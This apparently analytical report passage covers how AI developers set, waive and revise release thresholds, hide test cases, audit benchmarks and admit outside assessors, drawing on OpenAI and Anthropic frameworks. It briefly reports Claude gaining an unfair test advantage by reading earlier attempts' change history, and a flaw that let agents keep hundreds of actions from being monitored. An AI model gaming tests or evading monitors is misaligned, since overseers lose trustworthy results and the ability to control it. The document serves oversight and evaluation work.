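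Anthropic's guidance for teams that use its coding agent describes a similar routine. The team that owned an incident writes a test for it, and the test stays in the regression suite, which runs on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's instructions. In Anthropic's example, someone shortens the instructions for an agent that works on an insurer's customer portal and removes a line that seems redundant. The agent then writes a customer's name and phone number into a log. The insurer's general privacy check misses this because the details are in a free-text field, but a specific test catches it before the change goes live.

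Anthropic also recommends tracking how long it takes to turn an incident into a permanent test. If the retailer updates its agent every week and takes three weeks to write the test, any of the three versions released in that time could bring back the fault unnoticed.

Developers can also use an incident to test the review process that missed it. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug in idle sessions. Given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. Anthropic then began giving the reviewer access to additional code repositories. OpenAI similarly responded to sycophancy in the live version of GPT-4o by adding a launch test for it.

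*GRAFITE* (Lee, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM that turns user complaints into tests. When a user gives an answer a thumbs-down, an expert decides whether it reveals a real problem and, if so, writes tests for it. The system then runs these tests on successive models. In a demonstration with 110 tests, the overall pass rate rose from 58% for Llama 3.3 to 63% for Llama 4 Maverick, while the rate on reasoning fell from 83% to 33%. The drop is a reason to write more reasoning tests, but there were only six, too few to prove a decline. In a survey, eight users mostly liked the system, but their answers don't establish whether it prevents failures in live use.

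Adding past failures to a test changes what its score means. Suppose the retailer adds 100 difficult old conversations to its 1,000 ordinary cases, and the agent passes 70 of them. Its score falls from 92% to 90% even though the agent hasn't changed. If the engineers then fix the other 30, the score rises to almost 93%, but ordinary customers may notice no difference. The retailer should keep the old failures separate from the representative cases used for the 90% requirement.

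The success rate of Maiorano's marketing assistant drifted down as its test bank grew. Maiorano attributes the decline to harder tests and takes it as evidence that the team wasn't writing tests the assistant would easily pass. That may be right, but a slightly worse assistant would have produced the same pattern. The published results include no run of the original 59 cases after the eleventh of 38 runs. Rerunning them at the end would have helped separate the two explanations.

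### Keeping some cases hidden

Once developers know which conversations the agent failed, they can get it to pass the test without fixing the fault. Suppose the agent accepts a user's false claim to be a manager in 40% of possible wordings, and the developers train it on 20 conversations in which it did so. The new version may reject the claim in all 20 because it has learned those particular wordings. If it still accepts 40% of the others, it would fail about eight of 20 new conversations that test the same weakness.

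The engineers need to see some failures to work out the cause. A reasonable compromise is to give them half of the conversations and have a separate team keep the rest hidden. If the agent then passes every case the engineers have seen but only 60% of the hidden ones, they have mostly fixed the individual examples rather than their cause. The separate team should report only the pass rate and replace the hidden cases after a few rounds, because engineers who keep adjusting the agent until that rate improves will gradually fit it to those cases too.

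GRAFITE hides its tests from model developers for this reason. The agent shouldn't see the tests either. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of changes left by earlier attempts. It therefore advises coding teams to remove the test files from the agent's working copy before each run and to grade the result with a copy of the tests saved beforehand.

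Hidden cases are still a small sample. If the agent passes 20 out of 20, its failure rate on similar conversations could be as high as 14%. When a trick could get someone a refund, the retailer should also make the refund system check the person's identity, so that the agent can't issue the refund just because it believes the claim.

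## How thresholds are waived and revised

Suppose a new version of the refund agent succeeds in 913 of its 1,000 test cases. The lower bound on its true success rate is 89.7%, so it narrowly misses the 90% requirement. The retailer can still release it by waiving the requirement for this version only, or by revising the requirement, say to 89%, for this version and all later ones.

A waiver depends on facts about one release, and someone usually has to decide on it within days. A revision affects future versions, so it can wait for people who aren't working to a deadline. Teams easily confuse the two. If they waive the same threshold every month, they have in practice revised it. Lowering a threshold on the afternoon a version fails amounts to granting a waiver with no end date.

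### When a waiver makes sense

After 913 successes in 1,000 cases, there is about a 9% chance that the agent's true success rate is below 90%. If the retailer considers releasing a bad version 19 times as harmful as holding back a good one, it should hold any version with more than a 5% chance of being bad. Reducing the damage from a bad release would raise that threshold, but wanting to release the agent is no reason to change it. For example, if the retailer hires extra staff for four weeks to rescue failed conversations, a bad release might be only 9 times as harmful. The threshold would then rise to 10%, and the retailer should release the agent because the 9% risk is below it.

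A miss will do more harm again once the extra staff leave, so the waiver should expire that day. The retailer should record which threshold the agent missed and by how much, what makes the extra risk acceptable, who approved the waiver, when it expires and what happens then. Temporary waivers tend to become permanent if there is no default action when they expire. The retailer could have its software restore the previous version automatically unless the new one has met the requirement by then. Grading 200 conversations a day for four weeks will give the team 5,600 results, far more than the original test, so it will have much better evidence by the deadline.

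Nobody should be able to waive a hard limit, such as the one on unauthorised refunds, because a limit that a manager can waive for some versions is only a minimum level.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections before the company's leadership makes the final decision. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee has an oversight role.

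OpenAI's governance framework contains no waiver for a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. The company must add safeguards or not deploy it. But leaders would rarely need a waiver, because they judge what counts as acceptable. They can release a doubtful model by concluding that its risk is acceptable, and the record will show that it passed. The retailer can't do that with a lower bound of 89.7%. The closest thing to a waiver at OpenAI would be leadership deciding against the advisory group's recommendation, so outsiders would learn a lot if the company published how often that happens.

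The procedure for revisions is more explicit. OpenAI lets the advisory group, executive leadership and five senior officers, including the heads of safety systems and preparedness, propose changes to the governance framework. The legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and the company publishes them with its reasons within 30 days of making them. It assesses the whole framework at least once a year.

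Everyone who proposes a change works for OpenAI, and the framework doesn't require either board to approve it. The 30 days for making a change public also start when the change is made. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might be Critical, so a revision made at the start of a similar period could become public after the release it affected.

It is also unclear how strong OpenAI's preparedness function is. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

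Anthropic's scaling policy of October 2024 had stricter written rules for revisions. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. Anthropic also promised to publish each change before it took effect. These rules made revisions visible and gave more people a say, but the company still made a very large revision in February 2026.

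### Good reasons to revise

Once Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test could no longer show whether Astra's successor was more dangerous. A saturated test can still be used in a regression suite, but it is nearly useless as an indicator of a dangerous capability because every new model triggers the warning.

The threat can also change. If a larger share of conversations becomes hostile, the retailer has to lower the attack success rate it accepts. But if the payment system starts checking customers' identities, a trick that fools the agent does less damage, so the retailer can relax the agent's threshold without taking on more risk.

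Incidents expose gaps in what a threshold covers. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI mainly monitored the internal use of frontier models and its largest training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. After the breach, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The revision expanded monitoring to more runs without changing the definition of a dangerous action.

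Finally, a team may have misjudged its costs. If the retailer discovers that a bad release costs 38 units instead of 19, it should hold a version when the chance of a problem exceeds 2.6%, down from 5%. The computing power a safeguard uses also matters. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If that share fell to 2%, the company could justify monitoring much weaker models.

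Any of the four reasons can lead to a stricter or a looser threshold. Before approving a revision, the retailer should therefore ask whether the team would still have proposed it if it had made the newest version fail instead of pass. If every revision over two years let a failing release pass, the team probably would not have proposed it.

### A coding test that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench Verified measures how well AI models repair faults in real software, using tests to check each repair. OpenAI helped create it in 2024, and developers used it widely to compare models' coding ability. OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026. The Decoder reported that the company's audit found leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected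 correct repairs.

The figures imply that about 82 problems in a set of 500 are faulty. If the tests for those problems rejected every correct repair, a model that had never seen the answers couldn't score above about 84%. Only models that had memorised the answers the faulty tests accept could then pass a launch threshold of 90%. Developers couldn't fix this by adding 16 points to every model's score, because prior exposure raises some models' scores more than others'.

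The audit didn't cover the problems that models usually solved, so it couldn't show how many of those problems had tests that accepted bad repairs. Anyone who corrects a test after a disappointing result can leave the same gap. Suppose the retailer's engineers review the 80 cases that the refund agent failed and drop 40 that had the wrong answer key. The score rises from 92% to 95.8%. But if they also review the 920 passes and find that 46 were really failures, the corrected score is 91.0%. Engineers naturally look for mistakes among the failures, so the retailer should require them to check a random sample of passes too.

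OpenAI later withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro as well. A replacement test needs its own audit before anyone attaches a threshold to it.

### Thresholds that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause requires OpenAI to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

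Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The clause about rivals did loosen the policy, but the contrast somewhat exaggerates the change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) applied the medium limit to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the 2025 version grades what a model can do before safeguards. A very capable model with excellent safeguards could have passed under either version.

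Whether the clause is dangerous depends mostly on the third condition. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of people who try to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 90%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 91% and still be more protective than the rival. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, someone who tries both models would succeed about 18% of the time, up from 11%. If everyone who can get past OpenAI's safeguards could already get past the rival's, the adjustment adds no risk. OpenAI would have to judge which case is closer to the truth while under commercial pressure to choose the second. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

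The online response *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the revised framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it also pointed out that the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it didn't fit the new criteria, which required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion also needs a response from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from testing for it. Harmful manipulation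 returned as a category in May 2026, evidently because OpenAI wrote its governance framework to comply with new laws.

Anthropic's change in February 2026 went further. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for a model's capabilities. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that when careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. In exchange, it promised to issue regular risk reports and publish plans for improving its safeguards.

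Anthropic's argument is plausible for one company considered alone, but it works badly as a general rule. If three developers are within a month of one another, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all three would prefer to stop together. The condition also relies on the company that would have to pause to measure its own lead.

OpenAI's experience later that year supports both sides. In September the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models though no pledge required it, which shows that developers do sometimes pause voluntarily. But according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI then cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. On November 30 it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, beginning with whether developers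 can reliably monitor a model. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

Shared limits would address the problem of pausing alone. OpenAI says the limits could change as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. That is reasonable, but the developers would then need to agree on who decides that a safeguard has improved. If each company decides for itself, the proposal has the same weakness as the clause about rivals.

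### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI cited the breach and Astra's possible Critical capabilities, and said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. The new version is supposed to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment.

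OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of its framework by the start of December. It still used the existing one when it designated Astra as Critical on September 1. Four weeks later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as "working on a framework to codify these practices".

OpenAI's practices have already changed. The April 2025 text requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, but OpenAI now monitors the training of models like Sol, which was classified only as High. OpenAI said in November that it also requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

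Tightening the practice first and the document later was sensible in an emergency, since engineers shouldn't wait for a document to be revised before they isolate a dangerous model. Three months later, the delay is a problem because OpenAI can relax an unwritten practice without recording a revision, and outsiders can't tell which of the new measures are binding. In the November description, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions at each stage. A published framework should specify when that review is required.

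### Conflicts of interest

The people who know enough to set a threshold often gain from a low one. This worried participants in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). In autumn 2024, the researchers asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, and 166 of the 379 they invited took part.

The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that governments should be able to enforce them. They also agreed that conflicts of interest can distort the process, because a company that wants to stay below its limit may underestimate a risk, intentionally or not. Most wanted companies to publicly disclose when they exceed a threshold, but the experts disagreed about what a company should do next.

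The survey measures opinion, so it can't show how often conflicts of interest change decisions. Its questions also assumed that thresholds were useful, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. Still, respondents' agreement on outside verification counts against a threshold such as "acceptable levels" of risk, which nobody outside the company can check.

The retailer has a smaller version of the same conflict. If the head of customer service has promised the board savings from the agent, someone else should approve waivers. This could be someone in finance or legal, as long as their bonus doesn't depend on launching on time.

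### Assessors inside the company

Companies can reduce the conflict by letting outsiders examine their decisions. OpenAI has said that third-party assessment protects against "self-confirmation". In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

An earlier trial had shown that this can work. From July 21 to August 11, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the repairs. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, of which the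 public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the researchers couldn't disclose the redacted material on their own.

Time also limited the separate investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in which three outside researchers spent six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

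On November 16, OpenAI engaged four organisations for longer assessments. It linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent checks of its safety controls (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
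| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, and a second assessment still needs agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, with pre-approved models, documents and researchers, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

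Apollo's six assessors will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. Their terms are better than those of the summer trial in one important way: OpenAI may remove confidential information but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Employees' statements are harder to use. Apollo can't publish a claim from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo may report the refusal. The restriction protects readers from office rumours, but only an employee is likely to know about an undocumented waiver. If somebody lowered a threshold after seeing a bad result and left no record, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a claim.

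Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI had recently fired three people who worked on safety. Boise State Public Radio reported that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

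Zvi welcomed the four projects and considered the assessors credible, but noticed that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check matters most for waivers and revisions. Transluce may come closest, because it and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment for about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

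An assessor with that task would need less access than critics have asked for. It could start with a dated list of every threshold, the results OpenAI compared with it, the advisory group's recommendation and the final decision. Most of that could be published quickly. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's September principles for assessors, which include time to fix findings before publication. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less for a report that managers waived a threshold.

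### Replacing an old threshold

Teams can prevent most suspicious revisions by setting each threshold before they see the results it will apply to, and by dating each version of it. A revised threshold should apply only to systems the team tests after its date. If the refund agent fails at 89.7% and the retailer decides the following week that 89% is enough, the failed version still needs a waiver, and the new threshold applies only to later versions. If the test itself was faulty, however, the team should correct it and rescore every version the fault affected, including those whose scores it raised.

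Changing the test needs more care, because the old threshold may represent a different level of performance on the new test. Suppose the retailer replaces its test with one that includes more complicated requests. It runs the new test on four earlier versions whose performance with customers it already knows.

| Version | Success with customers | Old test, 90% to pass | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
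| March | 93% | 94% | 88% |
| May | 91% | 92% | 85% |
| July, later withdrawn | 84% | 91% | 78% |
| September | 92% | 93% | 86% |

If the retailer kept the 90% requirement, the new test would reject all four versions, three of which were good. A requirement of 84% would accept those three and reject the July version, which the old test had let through. The rule would be stricter even though the threshold is six points lower. A company can also leave its threshold at 90% for years and steadily weaken it by making the test easier.

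Four versions are too few to set the new requirement precisely, because any figure above 78% and up to 85% would separate them. A bad release would hurt the retailer far more than a delay, so the retailer should choose a figure near the top of that range. For the next few releases, it should also run both tests and hold any version that passes only one until somebody has explained why the results differ.

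Developers of frontier models could do something similar when they rewrite a framework, by publishing whether the new text would have led to the same decision on each model they released under the old one. For example, if OpenAI's next framework would have allowed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, readers would know that it was looser than the old one in at least one respect, even if its wording sounded stricter.
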